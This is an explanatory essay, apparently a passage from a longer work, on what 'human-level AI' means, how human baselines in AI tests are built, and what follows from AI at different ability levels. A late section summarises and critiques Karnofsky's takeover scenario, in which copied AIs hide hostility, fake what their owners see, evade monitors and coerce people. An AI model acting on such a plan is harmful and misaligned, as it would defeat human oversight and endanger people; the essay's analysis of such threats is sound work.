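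The people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every task" makes respondents think of ordinary tasks, while "all occupations" makes them think of the one likely to be automated last. The surveyed researchers' dates seem to shift by about half a century depending on the wording, so quoting only one of them leaves out much of the uncertainty.

The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions for "weakly general AI" and for the first general AI system, with different requirements. Those for the weak version include scoring in the top quarter on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and mastering an old video game. Those for the full version include passing for human in a two-hour conversation and assembling a model car. In July 2026, the community forecast was August 2028 for the weak version and October 2032 for the full one.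 Part of the four-year gap may be the time forecasters expect it to take for robots to become dexterous enough to assemble the car.

Comparisons between different groups of forecasters are much less informative. In 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 for AGI as the institute defines it, assuming that it arrives before 2100. That is eight years later than the AI researchers' 2042, even though the institute's definition leaves out most physical work. But we can't tell how much of the eight years comes from the definition, because the panel contains different people, who answered more than a year later and under an assumption that the AI researchers weren't asked to make.

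### Whether AI has already reached human level

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had claimed in 2023 that language models were already general and that people would one day see them as the first true examples of AGI.

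The four researchers start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do. They compare machines with an individual human, and since nobody knows everything or masters every field, they don't require a machine to do so. Erika Johnson, who reported on the essay for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The first includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third revolutionary scientific discoveries. The researchers think that the best models meet the first two tiers and that few people meet the third.

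They also consider speed, efficiency and profitability possible results of general intelligence, not part of it. So their claim covers human-level AI however slow or expensive it is, and it wouldn't follow that AI can replace workers.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* and at greater length in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations and that Chen and colleagues have weakened it to success on tests. Companies train models on questions that resemble the tests, so a high score may not carry over to the real world. They cite medical studies in which models became unstable after minor changes to the material. In another comparison, people often withheld judgment on a news source when there was little evidence, whereas language models tended to classify it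 confidently.

Researchers can check these factual claims again on each new model. The reply also cites an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but Chen and colleagues could accept that figure without changing their minds, because it depends on what AI costs and how widely companies use it.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about what the models can do. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which reports on the essay for philosophers, Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require forming new goals and pursuing them. Chen and colleagues concede that present models don't form independent goals, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when someone asks. The two sides agree about what the models do but disagree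 about whether general intelligence requires forming goals.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a different objection in the same discussion. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, could match a person's answers without being intelligent. He thinks we can reasonably infer intelligence from a human's behaviour but not from the same behaviour in a computer, because we know the human produces it in roughly the way we do. No test score could answer this objection, since it concerns how the model produces its answers. Someone who only wants to know whether AI can do an accountant's work can ignore the objection.

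Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the essay. Its definition refers to the tasks humans can do, but when critics say that some of these tasks require a body, Chen and colleagues accuse them of bias towards humans. Chen and colleagues rightly note that the physicist Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't make him less intelligent. But if cognitive tasks include controlling a body, a machine that can't do this fails some of them, so the argument depends on which tasks count as cognitive.

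*Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question of whether AI has reached human-level intelligence, because such intelligence is a "grab bag" of related abilities and the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. This objection seems right. For example, current models easily meet the standard of an ordinary adult answering written questions, but nobody has shown that any model outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every desk job.

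The dispute resumed when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, predicted that people would look back on "about this time", and perhaps this model, as the point when AGI was created. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he gave no definition and that Marcus objected that such announcements confuse the debate.

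OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve essentially all of these environments. The test partly answers an older objection from François Chollet, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes, that a high score on a familiar kind of test shows skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7% with the standard set-up, which removes that reasoning after each move. Letting Astra keep its reasoning is arguably closer to the human condition, since people remember what they have just tried, while the standard set-up is fairer for comparing companies' models. The foundation that runs the test says that neither result proves AGI, because the environments are closed and rule-bound,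 unlike the real world.

Huxiu traces the argument over Astra to four incompatible definitions of AGI. It associates OpenAI with economic value, Chollet with efficient learning, DeepMind with a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic with faster scientific research. People who use different definitions would go on disagreeing whatever the machines could do. This weakens Huxiu's argument that nobody would dispute AGI if it had arrived, and that the disagreement therefore shows it hasn't.

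AGI has also been defined by how much money it makes. *Keep the Future Human* mentions leaked documents according to which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has since replaced the AGI clause, and that Brockman now calls AGI more of a concept tied to the company's mission. A revenue target is easy to check, but a company could meet it by selling a mediocre system to enough customers.

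### Whether to drop the term

The forum post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* recommends avoiding the phrase. People vary widely and in many dimensions, so the phrase doesn't identify a level. An AI can also be dangerous without being a great composer or art historian. The phrase may also make people think of consciousness, which everyone has whatever their intelligence, and so believe that the danger begins when machines become conscious.

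Some readers defended "human-level AI" as shorthand for the median person, or for anything between the 10th percentile and the best. The post's author replied that risk doesn't suddenly jump when an AI passes the median, just as it wouldn't at an IQ of 95 or 126. Another reader cited a Metaculus question that compares an AI with graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science at leading universities. He had a physics degree from such a university but wasn't at all confident he would pass the test himself.

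In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) prefer the term "transformative AI", which refers to AI's effects rather than to human ability. Holden Karnofsky had defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term is useful because AI could change society enormously while still lacking many human skills, and anyone who waits for human-level AI before worrying would miss this.

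They admit that "transformative AI" is vague too, because others use "transformative" for almost any effect of AI on business. They therefore propose three levels. At the lowest level, AI irreversibly changes one important area, as nuclear weapons changed war. At the middle level, it spreads through the whole economy, as electricity did. At the highest level, it has effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

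"Transformative AI" is a better term than "human-level AI" for discussing consequences, but it is worse for describing a machine. Engineers can test what a model does as soon as they finish it, whereas its effect on society also depends on laws, prices and politics, and may take decades to appear. The term also doesn't help with estimating how long AI will take to get from ordinary to outstanding human performance, because both levels are defined by comparison with people.

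When setting a target for AI, it seems better to keep the comparison with people and state the conditions. "AI that prepares tax returns as accurately as the median accountant, for the same fee" is much longer than "human-level AI", but someone could test whether a system meets that description.

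## Who the humans are in tests of AI

When a company reports that its model beats the "human score" on a test, that score, called the human baseline, comes from particular people who took all or part of the test. Researchers choose whom to recruit, how much to pay them, how long to give them and how to turn their answers into one number. Each choice can move the baseline far up or down the human range.

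*An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) is unusually clear about who its human test-takers were and how they were scored. The researchers tested language models on 1,737 psychiatry questions and divided the same questions among 300 medical students in Shandong, China, who were close to qualifying. Six randomly chosen students answered each question, so each student answered about 35 questions on average (1,737 × 6 ÷ 300). The human score is the share of correct answers to each question, averaged over all the questions, and so describes a composite student. A practising psychiatrist would presumably score higher, and most adults far lower.

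Many tests have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers that introduce tests for language models, counted 146 papers with a baseline and 305 without one. Some baselines cover only the top of the human range. Programmers tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that this makes it hard to compare the programs with average players.

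Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025. They concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims that a model is superhuman, and they published a checklist for designing, running and reporting baselines. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, developers should likewise state how they recruited participants, how many took part, what qualifications they had, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. A developer without a baseline should explain why and offer some other point of comparison, such as expert judgment. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports against the standard and found that they gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and left a few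 out altogether.

### A person, an average or a panel

The ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet started in 2019, are puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

The original human baseline for the private puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI was two people. They scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a similar hidden set, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first time a model passed the nominal human baseline, but the model's score was lower than both original testers' scores.

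For the second version, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people from many occupations, up to 34 at a time in a conference room. Each person did a short tutorial and received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. The results give several human scores. People solved 62% of the grids they attempted overall and 66% in the final test. The average score per puzzle was 75%. Each puzzle was solved by at least two people, so the human score is 100% if two solvers are enough to count a puzzle as solved.

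The panel's 100% was guaranteed, because Chollet and colleagues removed puzzles that fewer than two people had solved. Even without that filter, a panel does much better than its individual members. If five people each have an independent 60% chance of solving a puzzle, at least one will solve it 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). *H-ARC* (2024) gave each puzzle from the first version to about ten people recruited online, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. An AI that scores 100% has matched the panel and may have outscored everyone on it.

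The averages may understate what people can do. The median time spent on a grid was 2.3 minutes, and someone who earns $5 per puzzle has good reason to abandon a hard one and try the next.

### GPT-4 among the lawyers

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% of test-takers on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. The score is a good example of how much a percentile depends on the comparison group.

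Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the top-10% figure fits a chart of results from a February exam in Illinois. Most February candidates have already failed in July, and they tend to do worse. The median was about 264 points out of 400 in February, compared with 282 in July. GPT-4's reported score was 298. Martínez estimated its percentile against three other groups:

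| Candidates | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who sat the July exam | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(His abstract gives about the 48th percentile for the whole exam in the last row.)

The drop between the last two rows comes from excluding the candidates who failed. If 30 of every 100 first-time candidates fail, the 62 that GPT-4 outscores include all 30 of them. It therefore outscores 32 of the 70 who passed, or about 46%. GPT-4's score of 298 is near the top of one group in the table but slightly below the middle of the first-time candidates who passed.

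VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 rejected this conclusion. Martínez reproduced their multiple-choice score but questioned how they had graded the essays, which make up half the exam. He also pointed out that people sit the exam without books, while GPT-4 had learnt from so much text that it was in effect sitting it with books open.

### METR's skilled professionals

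METR measures AI progress with the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculate it by fitting a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time people take on a task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when t equals h. The estimate of h therefore depends on whose times are used for t.

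For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR paid them bonuses for finishing and for being faster than the others. Even so, only 286 of their 558 attempts succeeded, and METR calculates task lengths from the successes alone. If three professionals finished a task in one, two and four hours, and two more gave up after eight, METR would record the task's length as two hours, the geometric mean of the three successful times.

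Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are and so makes models look weaker. METR left them out partly because contractors could often earn more by giving up and moving to another task. When Kwa and colleagues counted the failures and scored the contractors as if they were models, the contractors' horizon was about 90 minutes. In January, METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, more than three times as long, though the figure has changed since METR corrected an error in its method that March. The way METR paid the contractors made their horizon artificially low, so the comparison doesn't show that the model is better than they are.

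The contractors' unfamiliarity with the code has the opposite effect. On five real problems in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A repair that takes a maintainer ten minutes could therefore count as a task of 50 minutes to three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. A model that matches that person can still be much less useful than an experienced employee.

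The January 2026 version of METR's test includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* objects that just 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the leading models in 2025. METR itself now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

These problems affect the estimated horizons more than their growth rate. If METR's human times were all ten times too long, every horizon would be ten times too long. Horizons that double every seven months grow tenfold in about 23 months, so models would reach any given level about two years later than the chart suggests, but the growth rate would be the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would distort the growth rate too. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), acknowledges that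 this could affect estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the long tasks have no measured human times.

### Creativity tests

The divergent association task is to list ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. A program scores the list by how far apart the words are in meaning. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) reported that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people when it always chose the most likely next word.

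Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues later compared models with 100,000 people on the same task. The best models beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any model, and the top tenth were further ahead still. On a normal curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile and the average of the top tenth at about the 96th. In the earlier study, by contrast, a model was level with the top tenth.

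Such contradictions are common. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reviews studies that disagree on whether people or machines did better, and suggests that differences in method probably explain the disagreement. One of these studies compared ten chatbots with 20 psychology students working in pairs.

*Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) used a different word-association test, with a sample of adults chosen to represent the American population and a group of professional actors. Twenty leading models did about as well as the ordinary adults. The highest human score was 0.850 and the highest model score was 0.825, and a larger human sample would probably have had a higher top score.

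It is also doubtful that these tests measure the same thing in people and machines. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) argues that the divergent association task mainly measures novelty, and compares the models with a program that picks random words from a dictionary. Random words are usually unrelated, so such a program can do well on this task without any creativity.

### Where current systems stand

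A system with uneven abilities is far above people at some tasks and far below them at others. The table covers general-purpose models, and its right-hand column is only as reliable as the human baselines behind it.

| Task | People compared | Position of the best AI tested |
|---|---|---|
| Programming contest finals | The best student teams | Above every team (September 2025) |
| Persuasion by text | Elite debaters | Well above, if it can write faster and at greater length (2026) |
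| Forecasting world events | Superforecasters or professionals | About level (summer 2026) |
| Speeding up the training of a small model | Leading contributors to a public contest | Above on budgets up to about $3,300, below on larger ones (July 2026) |
| Word associations | A representative sample of American adults | Level with the average, below the best (2025) |
| Open-ended AI research | Researchers who had written a paper on the question | Far below (August 2026) |
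| Operating a computer by sight | Skilled professionals | Time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software (2025) |
| Making coffee | Almost any adult | A time horizon of about two minutes (2025) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two hours on software tasks, roughly sixty times its horizon for making coffee. Newer models are probably better at both, and at operating a computer.

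The AI research result comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Agents had already beaten expert baselines on research tasks with a fixed measure of success. To test agents without one, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to run the model and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

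The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault themselves. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had set aside 42 hours to explore ideas but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticised the basic design, the agents mostly added caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

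Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The graders had spent months on the same questions, so the standard was close to the top of the human range. Most adults couldn't have run even the first experiment. Opus 4.8 was therefore far above the median adult at this work but well below the specialists.

### Whether one number can rank them

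The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that placing minds on a single scale requires arbitrary choices. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by the goals a mind can achieve in various environments. To give a mind a single score, someone has to list the kinds of goals and environments, decide how much each counts and combine the results. Many ways of doing this are equally reasonable.

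Suppose an AI scores 100 at mathematics and 20 at handling objects, and a person scores 60 and 80. The person wins by 70 to 60 if the two tasks count equally, but the AI wins by 84 to 64 if mathematics counts for 80% of the total. No fact about the AI or the person determines which weights are right.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to become very capable without ever being humanlike overall. They credit the philosopher Susan Schneider with warning that people who expect humanlike AI before superintelligence may be caught off guard. They also think that one absurd mistake, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, because people fall for optical illusions. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that a model has the other abilities that tend to go with such a score in people.

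Their case is weaker if abilities go together, as people's do, because then the choice of weights matters less. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found the same pattern in almost all mental tests. Psychologists call what the tests have in common the general factor, or g. If every pair among k tests has a correlation of r, the best single summary of the scores accounts for this share of the variance:

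share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

For ten tests with correlations of 0.3, that is 37%. Psychologists disagree about the cause. Something that affects the whole brain, such as mutational load, could raise or lower all abilities at once. Different tests may draw on some of the same mental processes, or learning one skill may make it easier to learn another, as reading helps a child learn history.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found the same pattern of positive correlations and a general factor. In an earlier study, Ilić had estimated that one factor accounted for 85% of the variance. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed results from 29 models on 27 tasks and thought three factors described them better: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

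These samples probably exaggerate how closely the abilities are connected, because they mix small, weak models with large, strong ones. Psychologists who gave the same tests to a group ranging from four-year-olds to adults would also find a large general factor, mostly because of age. The tests were all text-based, so they can't show whether a model that reasons well is also good at physical tasks such as making coffee.

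AI models can also show a strong general factor and still have very uneven abilities. If each new model is better than the last at both mathematics and handling objects, the two abilities will be highly correlated among models. Yet all the models could be better than any person at mathematics and worse than a small child at handling objects.

This suggests that a weighted summary is more useful when the tests are strongly correlated. Suppose one researcher averages five tests and another averages five different ones. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8, the two averages have a correlation of 0.95 and rank models almost identically. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between the averages falls to 0.68. A summary can therefore track progress from one model to the next quite well even if nobody can justify its exact weights. It is much less reliable for ranking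 a model against a person, whose strengths and weaknesses follow a different pattern.

The weights can also be chosen to suit the purpose of the comparison. Statisticians calculate inflation by weighting each item's price by how much households spend on it, and the result is useful even though no household buys exactly that mix of items. An accountancy firm could likewise weight each task by the hours its staff spend on it. The weighted total would help the firm choose between two models, but a hospital using its own staff's hours might well choose the other one.

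## What follows from AI at the bottom, middle and top of the range

Besides skill and running cost, an AI's effects depend on how fast it works and how many copies its owner can run at once.

### Cheap work at the bottom

Employers rarely hire people who can only just do a job, because an hour of bad work costs nearly as much as an hour of good work. A machine may do equally bad work for a hundredth of the price. AI Impacts gives the example of a haircut that is slightly worse but cheap.

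Suppose a human translator charges $20 for a product description and makes a serious mistake in 2% of them, while an AI charges 10 cents and makes one in 20%. The AI saves $19.90 per description but makes 0.18 more serious mistakes on average, so it is cheaper overall if a mistake costs the seller less than about $110 (19.90 ÷ 0.18). A mistake about a garden chair probably costs less than that, but one about the dose of a medicine could cost far more. Once a low price has got a weak AI into the market, improving its skill matters more than cutting its price further. Making this AI free would hardly change the $110 limit, but halving its mistakes would raise it to about $250.

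A cheap AI can also do work that was never worth paying a person to do, such as reading every complaint a large company receives. For this kind of work, the number of copies matters more than the skill of each one. That is also true of some unpleasant uses, such as mass surveillance. The East German secret police had about 90,000 employees to watch a population of 16 million, and could read only a fraction of what people wrote. A government that can afford to run a million AI readers can pick out suspicious messages even if each one reads poorly.

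In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says he thinks AI is advancing "from the bottom of the ability ladder to the top" in many kinds of work, just as Anthropic's models went from mediocre to very strong programmers. Earlier machines mostly displaced people with particular skills, who could learn new ones. If AI instead displaces people of lower intellectual ability, retraining may not help, and he fears they could become an unemployed or very badly paid underclass.

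Amodei's ladder starts quite high up, though. A mediocre programmer is far above the median adult at programming, and the jobs he expects AI to disrupt soonest are entry-level office jobs, many of which go to graduates. Many adults who struggle with reading and arithmetic work as cooks, cleaners or carers, and machines still do that work badly. AI may therefore displace a capable junior lawyer before it displaces a hotel cleaner. Amodei's fear seems better founded within a single office occupation, since an employer would presumably replace the weakest workers first.

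### Replacing the median worker

Amodei uses farming to explain how machines usually affect workers. If machines do 90% of the work and people do the rest, each person can produce ten times as much. At 99%, each can produce a hundred times as much. Pay can keep rising as long as customers want all the extra output, but at 100% there is no farm work left for people. Workers in any one job can therefore become steadily more valuable until shortly before machines replace them entirely.

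About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and only a few per cent do now. Demand for food was limited, so the rest found work in factories and later in offices. Amodei doubts that workers will move into new kinds of jobs again, because an AI with most human mental abilities could do those jobs too.

One reply is that people will keep their comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, it should specialise in the work where its lead is largest and leave the rest to people. Amodei thinks this argument starts to fail when AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, because the small costs of dealing with people would then outweigh the value of what they produce.

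A stronger objection is that AI can be copied. People's wages are protected only while AI is scarce enough that all of it is used for more valuable work. If a company can run another copy for $1 an hour, and that copy does what an employee does, nobody will pay the employee much more than $1 an hour, so people could all find work and still not earn enough to live on.

Amodei accepts that many companies will be slow to adopt AI, but he still expects it to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

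AI of ordinary ability could also change who holds power. Amodei points out that dictators depend on people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse. Enough obedient AI guards and informers would remove this limit, even if they weren't especially clever.

### The argument from numbers

In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs no more capable than people could defeat all of humanity if enough copies coordinated to attack. He left aside why they would do so. The usual argument that AIs would win relies instead on a superintelligence that invents overwhelming weapons or manipulates everyone it meets.

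His argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Whoever trains the first human-level AI could therefore use the same computers to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky assumes that this happens in about 2036 and uses estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to arrive at several hundred million copies running for about a year each. To see where such a number could come from, suppose that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that a running copy does 10¹⁴ a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so

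number of copies = 10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 310 million

That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less computation, and might soon number in the billions. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), a later interview, describes his concern as an AI "population explosion".

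Karnofsky thinks the copies could be dangerous even without bodies. He compares them to an enormous population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. They could get people's help by paying, tricking or threatening them, and could operate robots and weapons remotely.

The number of copies is uncertain. Many models now reason at length before they answer, which takes more computation. If each copy needed a hundred times as much, there would be about 3 million copies instead of 310 million, still more than the number of people in the American armed forces. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, written by a non-specialist, judges Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but not dependent on such huge numbers.

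People could also switch the computers off. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well until they have their own servers, which they might get through human allies or by faking what a company sees on its own machines. But servers need electricity, repairs and eventually new chips, all of which still depend on many people. Until robots can do that work, people seem to have more leverage than he allows.

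The most doubtful assumption is that the AIs would act together. AIs with different owners would have different instructions, and a rebellious one would have to find out which others it could trust, without alerting the people and programs that monitor it. Any method that let one AI check another's intentions would also be very useful to their owners. But copies of the same model resemble each other more than any group of people do, and might reach the same decision without discussing it.

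Karnofsky doesn't think it would help for many companies and governments to have their own AIs, because the AIs might side with one another against all of their owners. He is right if the AIs would coordinate, but that is disputed. He expects some warning signs, but notes that people in revolutions often go from quiet to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win.

His AIs are also more capable than the phrase "human-level" suggests. Each can do anything a remote worker can do, and might have the skills of a scientist, a software engineer or a financial trader. Three hundred million copies of a median adult could probably earn a lot of money, but it is much less clear that they could invent new weapons.

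### When copies can replace ability

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three ways in which a system could surpass people. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, says it is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and worked on in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are. Either speed or numbers could make a system superintelligent even if no copy were more able than the median adult.

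Suppose a program has a fault that an outstanding engineer would have a 50% chance of finding in a day, and an average engineer a 0.1% chance. If n average engineers search independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This reaches 50% when n is 693. A company that can cheaply run 693 average copies doesn't need the outstanding engineer. It could also run one copy 693 times as fast, if each attempt were independent of the last. But if the average engineer's chance is zero, because finding the fault takes mathematics the engineer can't follow, no number of copies will find it.

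The company also has to recognise the right answer. With software, it can run the program and see whether the fault is gone. If it asks 693 average people for a theory of dark matter, one of them might conceivably write down the right one, but none of them could tell which it was, so the company would still need an outstanding person to judge the theories.

Copies of the same AI aren't independent either. They have learnt from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes, so the 693rd copy may mostly repeat what the first one tried. Giving them different instructions would help somewhat.

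Adding more people also doesn't help much when each step depends on the one before. If a proof takes an average mathematician two years of such steps, a thousand average mathematicians won't finish it much sooner, but one who works a hundred times as fast will finish in about a week, as long as every step is within their ability.

In Karnofsky's scenario, having many copies of an AI helps more with some tasks than others. It helps with breaking into computers because the copies can try many targets at once, they know immediately when an attempt has worked, and one success may be enough. Designing a new weapon seems to depend more on the quality of the AI's thinking, and on slow physical tests that neither more copies nor faster ones can avoid.

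### Geniuses or excellent students

Amodei's hopes for AI at the top of the range depend on speed and numbers as well as quality. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and able to run in millions of copies. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in his 2026 essay he imagines it as 50 million people. One million copies at fifty times human speed would do about as much thinking. According to Fortune (2026), he warned that such a country might be the most serious national security threat in a century.

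Amodei's definition doesn't include a price. Cost probably matters less for AI at this level than for cheap translators, because no employer can hire a second physicist as good as the best one alive, whatever the salary. But cost would still determine whether a company used the AI to look for a cancer treatment or to fill in tax returns.

More geniuses don't always help. Amodei compares the problem to an air force hiring more pilots when it has run out of planes. Cells take time to grow, clinical trials take years, and particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. But he thinks that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that having more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as frequent. He argues that a tiny number of people make these discoveries, often more than once each. He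 also argues that many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier, and that they often came from small projects.

Thomas Wolf, who co-founded the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, expects "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he recalls getting top marks throughout school and then finding he was a mediocre researcher. He could predict exam questions, but he could hardly invent anything that wasn't already in a book and found it hard to question what he had learnt. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine Einstein as a better version of a good student. Copernicus, for example, had to reject what nearly everyone believed about the Earth and the Sun.

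Many of the hardest AI tests consist of questions whose answers the examiners already know, which is the kind of exam Wolf was good at. He applies the same objection to "move 37", a surprising move that AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and that many people regard as creative. He considers it an excellent student's answer to a question set by the rules of Go. In his view, an achievement like Einstein's would be to invent a game as good as Go, and Fortune (2025) reported that he repeated this comparison in June 2025.

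Wolf and Amodei agree that a few discoveries account for most scientific progress, and both use the gene-editing technique CRISPR as an example, saying that it took about 25 years for anyone to see its potential. Amodei takes the delay as a sign that more talent would have helped, and Wolf as a sign that somebody had to ask an unexpected question. The delay is weaker evidence for either view than it looks, because for most of that time biologists didn't know that bacteria use certain repeated stretches of their DNA to fight viruses, which could only be confirmed by experiment. Biologists first noticed these repeats in 1987 but only worked out their function between about 2005 and 2007, and the gene-editing method followed in 2012.

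Wolf's evidence from school is thin. He mentions that Einstein failed his first university entrance exam in Zurich, but Einstein was 16, about two years younger than the usual age, and did well in mathematics and physics. Mathematical Olympiad contestants with higher scores also went on to achieve more as mathematicians. Wolf could reply that exam performance and originality may be related but different, and that AI companies mostly measure exam performance. He proposes testing whether a model that hasn't heard of a recent discovery would ask the questions that led to it. He admits this is difficult, because developers train models on almost everything people have written.

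Wolf wrote in March 2025 that language models hadn't generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. That claim now looks dated, since Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. But Wolf's main point still holds, because mathematicians had already posed those problems, and Wolf himself expected AI to soon find a proof more elegant than the best human ones.

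Fifty million excellent students would still change science a great deal. Amodei's list of great advances in biology includes reading genomes. The cost of reading a genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, largely through years of engineering that built on the original idea, which is the kind of work excellent students do well.

AI systems may be particularly well suited to AI research, because researchers can often test an idea on a computer within hours and express the result as a number. Amodei writes that AI already produces much of Anthropic's code, and that one generation of AI may be only a year or two from building the next on its own. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were much weaker than that. They chose poor approaches even when the researchers supplied the questions, so they lacked more than the ability to ask original ones. If AI learns to do the whole job,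 there would be little reason to expect its ability to stop at the level of the best human researchers.

### Misuse and the user's own level

The danger from misuse depends on how much more capable an AI is than the person using it, so it doesn't begin at any fixed level of human ability. An AI that knows as much as a chemistry graduate would be of little use to a malicious chemist, but it might help someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

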